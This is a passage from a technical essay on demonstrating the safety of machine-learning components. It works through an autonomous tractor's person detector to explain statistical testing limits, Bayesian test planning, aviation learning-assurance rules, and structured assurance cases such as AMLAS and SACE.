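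Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a popular way round this problem, in which engineers record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and then extrapolate the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

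The result depends on how often the system has to respond. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its response to each one must be almost perfectly safe. If a system received one input a day and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take about 16 months. The tractor has only 100 encounters a year, which makes it more like the system with one input a day, but staging each encounter takes minutes.

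Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a system has run for some period without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Confidence in a billion hours of safe operation would therefore require roughly a billion hours of testing.

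These arguments concern extreme targets. Ashmore (2014) shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case. He argues that they should measure it wherever they can, because a company that only follows a standard may miss reasonably practicable ways to reduce risk. Bishop accepts in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can't demonstrate the reliability levels avionics needs, but points out that other safeguards stop some software failures from causing accidents and that makers correct faults once they appear.

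The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough for those.

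Waymo had passed 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, so 275 million miles is no longer an unreasonable distance for a large fleet. But Waymo was already carrying members of the public when it drove those miles, and a regulator needs evidence before the public starts riding.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Strigini as agreeing with Kalra and Paddock about anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. Most makers have other evidence, such as earlier tests and records of how they developed the system, and Bayesian statistics can combine it with the results of a new test. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the results. However, when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily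 on the shape of the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply to cars, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε, plus a floor below which no real system could go. Many priors fit that statement. The method picks the one that gives the least support to the claim that the failure rate is below p. If the test has no failures, this worst prior puts a probability of θ on the rate ε and the rest just above p, so that

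confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the tractor's maker is 90% confident, before the test, that the detector misses no more than 1 person in 100,000. To become 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, the maker needs about 8,300 encounters without a miss instead of 30,000. If its prior confidence is only 10%, it needs about 57,000. For the American death rate, Zhao and colleagues find that 69 million miles are enough if the prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers is 90%, but 476 million are needed if it is 10%.

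The argument therefore depends on whether the 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems without ML, which engineers can verify by established methods. The tractor's stop device is such a subsystem. They also consider a less demanding claim of 1 failure in 1,000 miles, intended for industrial and farm vehicles. Strong prior confidence reduces the test for that claim from about 3,000 miles to under 1,000. A learned detector has no comparable basis for 90% confidence, so its maker should expect to run close to the full test.

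The method also requires much more testing after a failure. Suppose the maker's floor is 1 miss in 10 million. If the detector misses one person, the required test grows from 8,300 encounters to about 77,000, compared with 47,000 under the ordinary formula. This is because the maker's stated beliefs are consistent with the view that a good detector would almost never miss anyone, and on that view a single miss is strong evidence that the detector is bad.

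Test records also have to show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares assessors who know whether a failure was a miss or a false alarm with assessors who know only that something failed. In one calculation, a car's safety monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about a thousand times as many further successes to regain confidence as one who doesn't. Under weaker prior beliefs, no number of further successes is enough. The less informed assessor's calculation, though meant to be cautious, is dangerously optimistic. The figures are illustrative rather than taken from a real car. To avoid the problem, a manufacturer only has to log misses and false alarms separately.

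### Where the assumptions fail for learned components

All these formulas assume independent trials from the conditions in which the system will work. For ML components, both assumptions are fragile.

A maker that counted each picture as a trial could reach 30,000 trials with 50 minutes of video at ten pictures a second. At 120 pictures per encounter, that video contains only 250 encounters, which is enough to rule out a miss rate of about 1 in 80. Salako and Muhammad likewise count each decision by a car's safety monitor as one trial, however many camera readings it uses. Even encounters can be too alike to count as separate trials. If thirty actors in thirty coats walk past the tractor a thousand times each, and the coat largely determines whether the detector sees them, the test is closer to 30 trials than to 30,000.

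Salako and Muhammad also calculate how confidence changes when an assessor isn't sure that trials are independent. It rises with the first successes, as usual, but eventually falls towards zero as the run without failures gets longer. A very long run without failures can mean that the system is good or that conditions stayed easy, and a cautious assessor can't tell which.

The test conditions matter as much as the number of trials. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, includes the same zero-failure rule as a criterion for how far to drive a car in testing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that the rule is valid only if the test covers the relevant hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, so the company also has to justify its choice of route. The tractor's maker would learn very little about its performance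 in October from thirty thousand encounters on dry June afternoons.

Rare situations can also account for most of the risk, as encounters beside tall crops do for the tractor. A random sample of 1,000 encounters would include only about 20 of those.

If the maker retrained the detector and were certain that the new version was no worse than the old one, it could carry over every encounter from the old test. With less certainty, the benefit shrinks quickly. In the car example from Zhao and colleagues, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs 19 million more miles, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million. With the tractor's figures, the same formula gives about 2,400 further encounters at 99% and 22,000 at 80%, after the first 8,300. At 80%, testing the new version from scratch would take fewer encounters,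 provided the maker could justify the original 90% confidence for it too. It is hard to justify being 99% sure, because retraining can improve a detector on average and still make it worse beside the crops.

### Scenario tests and simulation

A maker can stage rare situations instead of waiting for them. In scenario-based testing, engineers list the situations that matter, test each one repeatedly, and weight the results by how often each occurs in service. The tractor's maker can stage as many encounters beside tall crops as it likes, although a working tractor has only about two a year.

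The weakness of scenario testing is that its list of scenarios may be incomplete. A situation nobody thought of, such as a dog in long grass, gets no tests and adds nothing to the estimated risk, though a tractor working in the field for a season may come across it. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) models both approaches for cars and finds that scenario testing is neither always better nor always worse than driving. It also finds no settled answer to when scenario testing may stop or how much risk remains afterwards. A sensible maker would use scenarios for the dangers it knows and ordinary field work to look for others.

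Simulation lets developers test many more scenarios than they could on roads. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. But simulated miles are evidence of safety on the road only to the extent that the simulator matches real conditions. If dew on the lens causes one miss in every 5,000 encounters and the simulator doesn't include dew, a billion simulated encounters can't show that the detector misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 on the road.

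The EU's 2022 rules on approving fully automated vehicles therefore require manufacturers to assess the credibility of their simulation tools by documenting the models' assumptions and limits, checking the software for errors, and comparing its results with physical tests. The tractor's maker could stage 500 encounters with people beside tall crops and reproduce each one in the simulator. Suppose the detector misses 12 people in the field and 11 in simulation. If only two people are missed in both, the simulator is producing misses for the wrong reasons, even though the totals are close. The maker then has no grounds for trusting the simulator on a new version of the detector or a taller crop.

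Engineers also need simulation to interpret some real tests. If the tractor brakes for a shape in the grass and nothing happens, they have to work out whether it would have hit anyone had it kept going. Salako and Muhammad explain that the accuracy of a simulated replay depends on its models. Their method assumes the resulting labels are correct.

### Separate estimates for each situation

A single miss rate can hide the situations in which a detector is weak. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dusk, and updating it as results arrive. An overall estimate then weights the situations by how often they occur. For each situation, the estimated success rate is

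(successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

and the uncertainty is 2 ÷ (trials + 2), so it starts at 1 and shrinks as evidence accumulates.

They trained YOLOv12, a widely used type of detector, on BDD100K, which has 100,000 driving images labelled by weather and time of day. They then checked how many people it found in 10,000 other images, out of all the people in them.

| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
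|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall figure matches performance on a clear day and conceals the collapse in fog. Weighting the situations by frequency gives the same 65%, but with about 21 times the uncertainty, because the method doesn't let the plentiful daytime data make up for the lack of foggy data. (These rates count every person in every image, including distant and half-hidden ones, so nobody should compare them with the tractor's misses per encounter.)

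Twenty-two people is a small sample, but if the detector really found 65% of people in fog, the chance of it finding five or fewer of the 22 would be roughly 1 in 10,000. That calculation treats the 22 as independent, although several may come from the same picture. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures can cluster within a situation, for instance among people in dark clothes at night. They assume the failure rate in each situation stays constant, and their method can't account for situations missing from the list.

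The number of situations grows quickly too. Five kinds of weather, four of light, four crop heights and six postures make 480 combinations for the tractor. Testing each with 1,200 encounters would require the maker to stage 576,000 encounters. It has to merge most of the combinations and keep separate only those where it has reason to expect trouble, such as those with tall crops.

### Near misses as a substitute

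Because serious failures are rare, makers also count more common events, hoping that these are related to serious failures. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) bases test plans on two years of Californian data on disengagements, in which control passes from the car to its human driver. Zhao and colleagues accept disengagement trends for planning a test programme but reject them as a basis for safety claims. A company can reduce its disengagements without making the car safer, by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

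For the tractor, a natural substitute is a late detection, in which the detector marks a walker at eight metres instead of twenty. If there were 20 late detections for every miss, the maker would learn about changes much sooner by counting them, but this works only while the ratio stays the same. Retraining might fix late detections of people who are walking but do nothing for people lying in the crops, whom the detector never marks. The count of late detections would then fall sharply while the most dangerous misses continued. Late detections are therefore much more useful for warning that the detector has got worse than for showing that it has improved.

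### A test plan for the tractor

A test of 30,000 encounters in natural proportions would include only 600 beside tall crops. If the detector missed no one in those 600, the test would rule out miss rates of 1 in 200 or higher, but the requirement there is 1 in 400. The maker therefore needs 1,200 encounters beside the crops and 29,400 elsewhere, spread over the seasons, with as many different people, clothes and postures as possible. It should start beside the crops, because the present detector misses 1 person in 40 there and would fail within days, before the maker had paid for the rest of the testing.

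The maker could shorten the test by changing the requirement. In the open field the stop device fails in only about 6 encounters in 10,000, so misses there matter less. If the detector missed 1 person in 600 beside the crops and 1 in 2,000 elsewhere, the rate of joint misses would be

0.02 × 1/600 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 1/2,000 × 0.0006 ≈ 0.00000096,

just inside the limit of 1 in a million. Showing this takes 1,800 encounters beside the crops and 6,000 elsewhere, about a quarter of the original total. In exchange, the tractor relies more heavily on its stop device.

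The maker should record every encounter so that it can run a retrained detector on the same recordings overnight instead of hiring the actors again. This works only while the camera and its position stay the same. The developers must also never see the recordings, because if they train the detector on the people it missed, those recordings can no longer be used to test it.

No plan of this size can demonstrate the joint-miss rate directly, since that would take 3 million encounters. The calculation above assumes that, beside the crops, the stop device fails in one encounter in 50 whether or not the detector has missed the person. To check this, the maker needs about 150 detector misses in which the stop device works every time. The present detector would produce that many misses in about 6,000 encounters beside the crops, but a detector that met the 1 in 400 requirement would need 60,000.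 As the detector improves, the maker has to rely more on the design of the two devices, and on how they respond to the same crops, to argue that they won't fail together.

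## Evidence from how the model was built: the aviation approach

Testing alone can't show that airliner software meets aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, just as it can't show that the tractor meets its limit on joint misses. Regulators therefore also judge the software by how its developers built it, and they are now extending this approach to ML.

### What DO-178C and ARP4754 require

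ARP4754 covers the aircraft and its systems. Engineers work out how each function could fail and grade the effects by severity. The grade determines the development assurance level (DAL), which is A for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. Engineers then write requirements for each system, check that they are correct and complete, and assign them to individual hardware and software items.

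Under DO-178C, which covers the software, developers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level ones detailed enough to program from, then into code. They trace every step in both directions. They must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. At level C, their tests must run every statement in the code. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and someone other than the author must check much of the work.

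SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing aviation's ML standard, describes how ML breaks this chain. A machine produces the low-level design, so nobody can trace it to what the function needs. Running every statement also proves very little, because a neural network does mostly the same arithmetic on every picture. One picture of an empty field can run nearly all of the detector's code.

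### Learning assurance step by step

In Europe, EASA replaces the missing steps with what it calls "learning assurance". EASA developed it in a joint project with Daedalean, a company that was trying to get ML products certified. The fullest final version is in a concept paper EASA published in March 2024. The paper isn't binding, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval.

Engineers usually draw software development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA draws learning assurance as a W, which is two Vs joined together. The first V covers data and training and ends with a verified model. In the second, developers put that model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

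The applicant begins with requirements for performance, safety and security. It describes the operational design domain as a set of parameters with ranges, which for the tractor might include light, crop height and distance. It also sets requirements for the data, such as accuracy, origin and label quality.

The applicant then collects and labels the data and divides them into three sets. Developers train the model on the training set, compare candidate models on the validation set, and keep the test set for verification. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data point with the other two. The applicant must also show that the data cover the whole domain and contain situations in the right proportions.

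One way to check coverage is to divide the domain into boxes and count the data points in each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes this as a significant hurdle when there are many parameters. With 14 parameters, each split into three ranges, there are 3¹⁴ or about 4.8 million boxes. EASA asks applicants to cover all pairs of parameters when they evaluate the model's performance, which reduces the number to 91 pairs with nine combinations each, or 819. But a detector could do well on every pair and still fail when three conditions occur together, such as low sun, tall crops and a crouching child.

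The EU-funded research project MLEAP looked for practical methods to assess data, generalisation and robustness. EASA reports that the project found data completeness has to be assessed case by case with several methods, and that this takes extensive expert work and judgement in most cases. One of the project's tools compresses the data into two or three dimensions and plots it so that an engineer can look for gaps. The plot might reveal a shortage of pictures taken at dusk, but it may look complete even if the data contains no pictures of a person lying in the grass.

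Before training, the applicant records the model's architecture, the learning algorithm and the expected performance. It must also put a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's error rate in development and in service. In one classic result that EASA cites, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, smaller than

√[(d × ln(2n ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ n]

where n is the number of training examples and d measures how complex a pattern the model could fit. Suppose d is 1 million, which is low for a modern detector, and the maker has 100 million pictures. At 95% probability the bound is 0.23, so the error rate in service could be 23 percentage points higher than in training. Getting the bound below 1 in 10,000 would take over 2 quadrillion pictures. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests deriving them from a large independent test set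 instead. The tractor's maker would then be back to staging tens of thousands of encounters.

After training, developers run the model on the test set and pass the results to the safety assessment. They check that small disturbances such as sensor noise don't change the output much, and they test the model in fog, on inputs from outside the domain and on inputs designed to fool it. Mathematical proofs can help, but according to EASA they appear limited to local evaluations. An engineer might prove that the detector still marks one particular walker when every pixel changes slightly, but not that it marks every walker. EASA's 2024 paper left details of both robustness and the generalisation bounds open until MLEAP had delivered its results.

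Next, developers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and repeat the tests there, because a change in number format or math library can alter its output. Using graphics processors requires extra guidance because existing hardware rules don't account for their complicated timing.

In the last step, the applicant reassesses the design domain, confirms that the test data cover it and makes sure that every requirement has been verified. At some assurance levels, EASA wants certain objectives met "with independence", which in aviation means that someone other than the developer does the checking. If the applicant can't fully meet the learning assurance objectives, it may need a safety net, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional back-up. Makers in other industries can follow similar steps in AMLAS, a method from the University of York.

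### A helicopter weight estimator

Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, apply these steps to a real airborne model. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload, which gives a very conservative figure. The model estimates the weight at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. A terrain-warning system could use the estimate. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, assumes the estimator needs level C.

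| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Average error on the test set | Below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight |
| Share of the variation in weight that the model explains | Above 80% |
| Generalisation | At least 99% probability that both figures, across the whole domain, are within 5% of their test values |
| Numerical stability | The smallest possible change to the inputs moves the output by less than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
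| Computing time | Less than 1 millisecond |
| Match between trained and installed model | Identical output, bit for bit |

The generalisation requirement loosens the limits to 3.15% and 76% for flights outside the test set. If an input falls outside the domain, the software must mark the estimate as invalid. The team also replaced some of the network's standard mathematical functions with simpler ones whose output can't exceed fixed limits, which prevents numerical overflow and saves computing time. They stored the learned parameters separately from the code, so developers can retrain the model without redoing the code's documentation. Valot and colleagues ran the software on older avionics computers and consider it suitable for use on board.

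These requirements can be tested with little data. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the takeoffs are independent, about 1,500 takeoffs are enough to estimate the average error to within 5% at 99% confidence. So few are needed because the requirement limits only the average error, which can be small even if a few errors are large. Suppose the estimate is off by 2% of the maximum weight on 99 takeoffs and by 40% on the hundredth. The average error is then 2.4%, and the model passes. If real takeoff weights have a standard deviation of 12% of the maximum, the model also explains about 86% of the variation and passes that requirement too. But if the 40% error is an underestimate, a warning system could calculate that the helicopter will clear a ridge that it can't. For use in a warning system, the requirements should also limit how often the model badly underestimates the weight.

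### Levels of AI

EASA asks for more evidence as the AI takes over more of the decision and as the effects of a failure get worse. It grades the AI's share of the decision with its levels of AI.

| Level | What the AI does | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No direct contact with the AI |
| 1A | Adds to the information a person has | Decides and acts |
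| 1B | Helps a person to choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out actions towards the person's goal | Oversees and can override |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Oversees and can override |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Safeguards from a distance |
| 3B | Decides and acts | None |

A higher level of AI adds objectives, while a higher assurance level makes more of them compulsory and requires independent checks on some. The two scales are separate, so a system that only informs a pilot can still be safety-critical if the pilot has no other way of noticing an error.

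Under the 2024 paper, EASA initially accepts ML trained on labelled data only at assurance level C or below, and ML trained on unlabelled data only at level D. It gives limited operating experience as a reason for these caps. It accepts no component that keeps learning in service. The tractor's detector would not qualify, because it acts without a person, which makes it AI level 3B and puts it outside the 2024 guidance, and because aviation would normally assign assurance level B or higher to a function whose failure could kill someone. For conventional equipment, an independent back-up such as the stop device can justify a lower assurance level, but EASA doesn't allow such reductions for ML components yet.

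### Rules still in draft

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for levels 1 and 2, according to the announcement, which Avionics and Testing Innovations reprinted as *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to build this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed only the first proposal.

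EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds level 3, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes two ideas that could loosen the present limits. An applicant that shows its AI makes operations safer overall could get the assurance level lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Applicants could also run a system in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data as evidence.

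ED-324, which SAE International calls ARP6983, is meant to give developers an agreed way of meeting such rules. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects regulators to recognise it as a means of compliance. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before service, up to level C, and it leaves out security and human factors. The committee began work in 2019. A ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but the target has since slipped to the end of that year. According to EUROCAE, a study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

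The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is less specific. When it published its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, it said the industry lacked a method for assuring AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the roadmap contains no dates for milestones, whereas EASA's does. The FAA planned to take part directly in AI projects and to ask applicants to disclose their use of AI early, according to Urban Air Mobility News. This approach gives the FAA flexibility but leaves applicants with less to design against. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, call the two regulators' approaches "complementary, yet presently different", so a company that sells on both continents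 may have to prepare for both.

### Does a good process yield a safe model?

The best argument for relying on process is aviation's record. Airliners have flown for decades with software built to DO-178C and its predecessors, and investigators have seldom traced a crash to code that didn't meet its requirements. But in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a flight-control function pushed the nose down in response to faulty readings from a single sensor, much as Boeing had designed it to. Checking code against requirements can't correct a dangerous requirement. Data, rather than written requirements, specify much of what an ML component should do, so a team could complete every step of learning assurance and still have a detector that misses people lying down, because nobody thought to photograph them.

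The record also doesn't show how much of the safety comes from the process. Redundant equipment, trained pilots and experienced manufacturers may account for much of it, and there are no good measurements of how much more often level C software fails than level A software. For ML there is hardly any record to examine. PilotEye, a camera system from Daedalean and Avidyne that warns pilots of other aircraft, was intended to reach level C. AIN (2025) reported in June that regulators had completed two of four audits and that the companies expected approval by the end of the year. In October PilotEye was still in certification, and AOPA, an American pilots' association, quoted a prediction that Daedalean's system would probably be the first safety-critical ML product in civil aviation.

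Supporters of learning assurance can reply that nobody proposes relying on process alone. EASA also requires test results, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that tests alone wouldn't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite test set covers every possible input. The combination works best when the process helps keep the test valid. If pictures from the tractor's test set had slipped into the training set, the detector's miss rate would look lower than it really is. An independent check of the data sets could reveal the mistake, but running the same test again wouldn't.

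The process is much harder to use as a reason for testing less. With 90% prior confidence that its detector misses no more than 1 person in 100,000, the tractor's maker needed only 8,300 encounters instead of 30,000. Suppose the maker based that 90% on having followed learning assurance. An assessor relying only on the process's track record would want to see at least 29 earlier detectors from it, all of which had met the goal, because a process that produced good detectors only 90% of the time would still produce 29 in a row about 5% of the time. Showing that each detector had met the goal would take hundreds of thousands of encounters. Shadow operations could supply some of those encounters without putting an unproven detector in control.

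## Writing the assurance case

The tractor's maker now has a risk limit, test results and records of how it built the detector. A test report gives a miss rate without explaining why that rate is low enough or what protects the people the detector misses. The maker explains both in the assurance case, so that somebody outside the company can check the reasoning step by step.

### Notations and parts

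A maker can write its case as prose, but gaps are hard to spot in a long document, so engineers usually draw the argument as a tree that starts from one top claim and ends in evidence. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

| Part | In GSN | In CAE | Tractor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Goal | Claim | No walker's yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in a million |
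| Context | Context | Wording of the claim | One hillside field, in daylight, without fog or snow |
| Strategy | Strategy | Argument | Give each hazard a share of the risk limit |
| Sub-claim | Goal | Claim | The detector misses at most 1 person in 2,000 in the open field |
| Evidence | Solution | Evidence | Report on 6,000 staged encounters |
| Assumption | Assumption | Wording of the argument | A walker steps into the tractor's path at most ten times a year |

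*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument in CAE as a rule that connects a claim to the sub-claims or evidence below it. CAE therefore encourages the writer to give a reason for every step. In GSN the writer can leave out the strategy, but context and assumptions have their own symbols, which makes them harder to overlook.

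They are worth the extra symbols because the top claim can become false without any change to the tractor. If a villager starts training a dog in the field and steps into the tractor's path forty times a year instead of ten, their risk quadruples.

Engineers also reuse argument structures as patterns, with curly brackets around the parts that each project must fill in. This saves work, but an argument that was sound for one machine may not suit another.

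### AMLAS stage by stage

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides patterns for the part of the case that covers an ML component. A team works through the method's six stages while developing the component, and returns to earlier stages when it finds a problem.

| Stage | What the team produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Description of the component, its role and its surroundings; the safety requirements it must meet | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment |
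| Requirements | Measurable requirements on performance and robustness; results of checking them | The ML requirements correctly express the safety requirements |
| Data | Data requirements and reasons for them; three data sets; a log of how the team made them | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| Learning | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The team chose a suitable approach, and the model passes the internal tests |
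| Verification | Results on independent data and, where possible, mathematical proofs | The model meets each requirement on inputs that the developers never used |
| Deployment | A log of assumptions; results of tests in the complete system | The component still meets its safety requirements once installed |

Paterson and colleagues work through the stages with a car's stop-sign detector. During scoping they ask how many signs the car will pass and how many missed signs would be acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They arrive at three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

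The 95% figure needs careful wording. If it is an average over all frames, a detector that never recognises one sign in twenty could still pass by recognising the others in every frame. The tractor's maker avoids this problem by counting misses per encounter.

In the requirements stage, the team replaces all three requirements with a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure that combines missed objects, false detections and position errors. The detector must keep that score in rain, fog and glare, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Paterson and colleagues add that the team must show that a model with this score meets the three original requirements, because very accurate positioning could otherwise make up for missed signs in the score.

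The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team removes signs that don't exist on British roads. Pictures of heavy rain are scarce, so the team adds artificial ones. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The example lists four grades each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations.

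In the learning stage, developers can also change what a model learns to do. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It would have changed the dose of a blood-pressure drug abruptly in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The developers retrained it with a penalty for abrupt changes, and the figure fell to 8%, which is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The team can't tell from the development log whether 8% is safe, so it needs a requirement to judge the figure against.

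For verification, Paterson and colleagues recommend data in which difficult cases are more common than they will be in service. Such data help to find weaknesses, but the raw miss rate will be higher than the rate in service. The team therefore has to weight the results by how often each situation occurs in service, as the tractor's maker does for encounters beside tall crops.

Deployment can reveal hazards that designers hadn't identified, even after a successful verification. After a prostate cancer system had been through AMLAS, its team learned in use that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to revise its hazard analysis.

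The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* covers models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before use. It assumes that earlier safety work has identified the right requirements for the component. AMLAS offers a free tool that assembles the case as the team completes each activity. The tool helps with the layout, but the team still has to judge whether the argument holds.

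### Extending the case to the whole tractor

SACE, a companion method from York, covers the autonomous system around the component (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*). The argument starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and has separate parts for operation inside and outside the conditions the system was designed for. For the tractor, the second part covers fog that rolls in halfway through mowing.

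SACE has eight stages:

1. define the operating context
2. identify hazardous scenarios
3. write a "safe operating concept", which sets out how the system must behave to keep those scenarios safe
4. derive safety requirements from it
5. justify the design
6. manage the failures that the design could introduce
7. deal with operation outside the defined context
8. verify the system.

The team repeats the work on requirements, design and failures at each level, from the whole machine down to its subsystems. Black squares on the diagrams mark places where the team must also argue that something the case relies on, such as the list of hazards, can be trusted. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose operating context lists "doors". Some doors are glass, which a laser scanner may not detect, so the context also has to specify what the doors are made of.

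SACE does not define how safe is safe enough, so the maker has to supply its own risk limit and justify it. SACE also covers only the period before the system enters service.

UL 4600 deals more with the contents of the finished case than with the order of work. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) notes that ISO 26262 requires a safety case, while UL 4600 prescribes what a case for an autonomous vehicle must contain. The tractor's maker could use UL 4600 to check for missing topics, although the standard focuses on road vehicles.

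The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") puts an ethical argument on top of SACE and AMLAS. It also has a separate part for general-purpose models, which would matter if the detector were built from one. For the ethical argument, the maker must show that it has distributed benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy fairly. One claim is that no group has an unacceptable combination of roles, such as bearing risk without benefiting.

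Walkers on the footpath seem to be such a group. The maker's best answer is that a tractor within the limit would make them safer. A fleet of 1,000 of these tractors would strike at most 0.1 walkers a year, compared with 2 for ordinary tractors. The present design would strike about 10, which exceeds the limit. Habli and colleagues admit that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements, so a maker will often have to work out such answers itself.

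Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates, aimed mainly at generative AI and other systems whose abilities developers discover only after training. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types. For example, a claim can be absolute, relative to an older system, or limited to certain conditions. Users of a template must state any threshold or comparison system, the quality criteria for the evidence, and the changes that would require a new check. The last requirement is useful for the tractor too, because retraining the detector should prompt a new check of every claim that depends on the detector's test results.

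### Arguing two criteria side by side

"Acceptably safe" can mean that the risk is below a limit, or that the maker has done everything reasonable to reduce it. If a case mixes these meanings, readers can't tell which one a piece of evidence supports. Splitting the top claim into two branches at the start, one for each meaning, makes the case clearer.

The first branch contains the numerical limit, and its main evidence is a test on independent data. The second contains the ALARP argument, supported by the record of what the developers did to improve the data, the training and the monitoring. That record can't show that the tractor meets the limit, because the developers were still changing the detector at that stage. The final test measures the risk without reducing it, so it adds little to the ALARP branch.

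Both branches are necessary because a system can satisfy one and fail the other. A network that misreads one stop sign in 200 may be the best that anyone can build at a reasonable cost, but a car that relied on it alone would repeatedly fail to stop at junctions. A detector can also meet its limit even though a cheap improvement would make it much safer.

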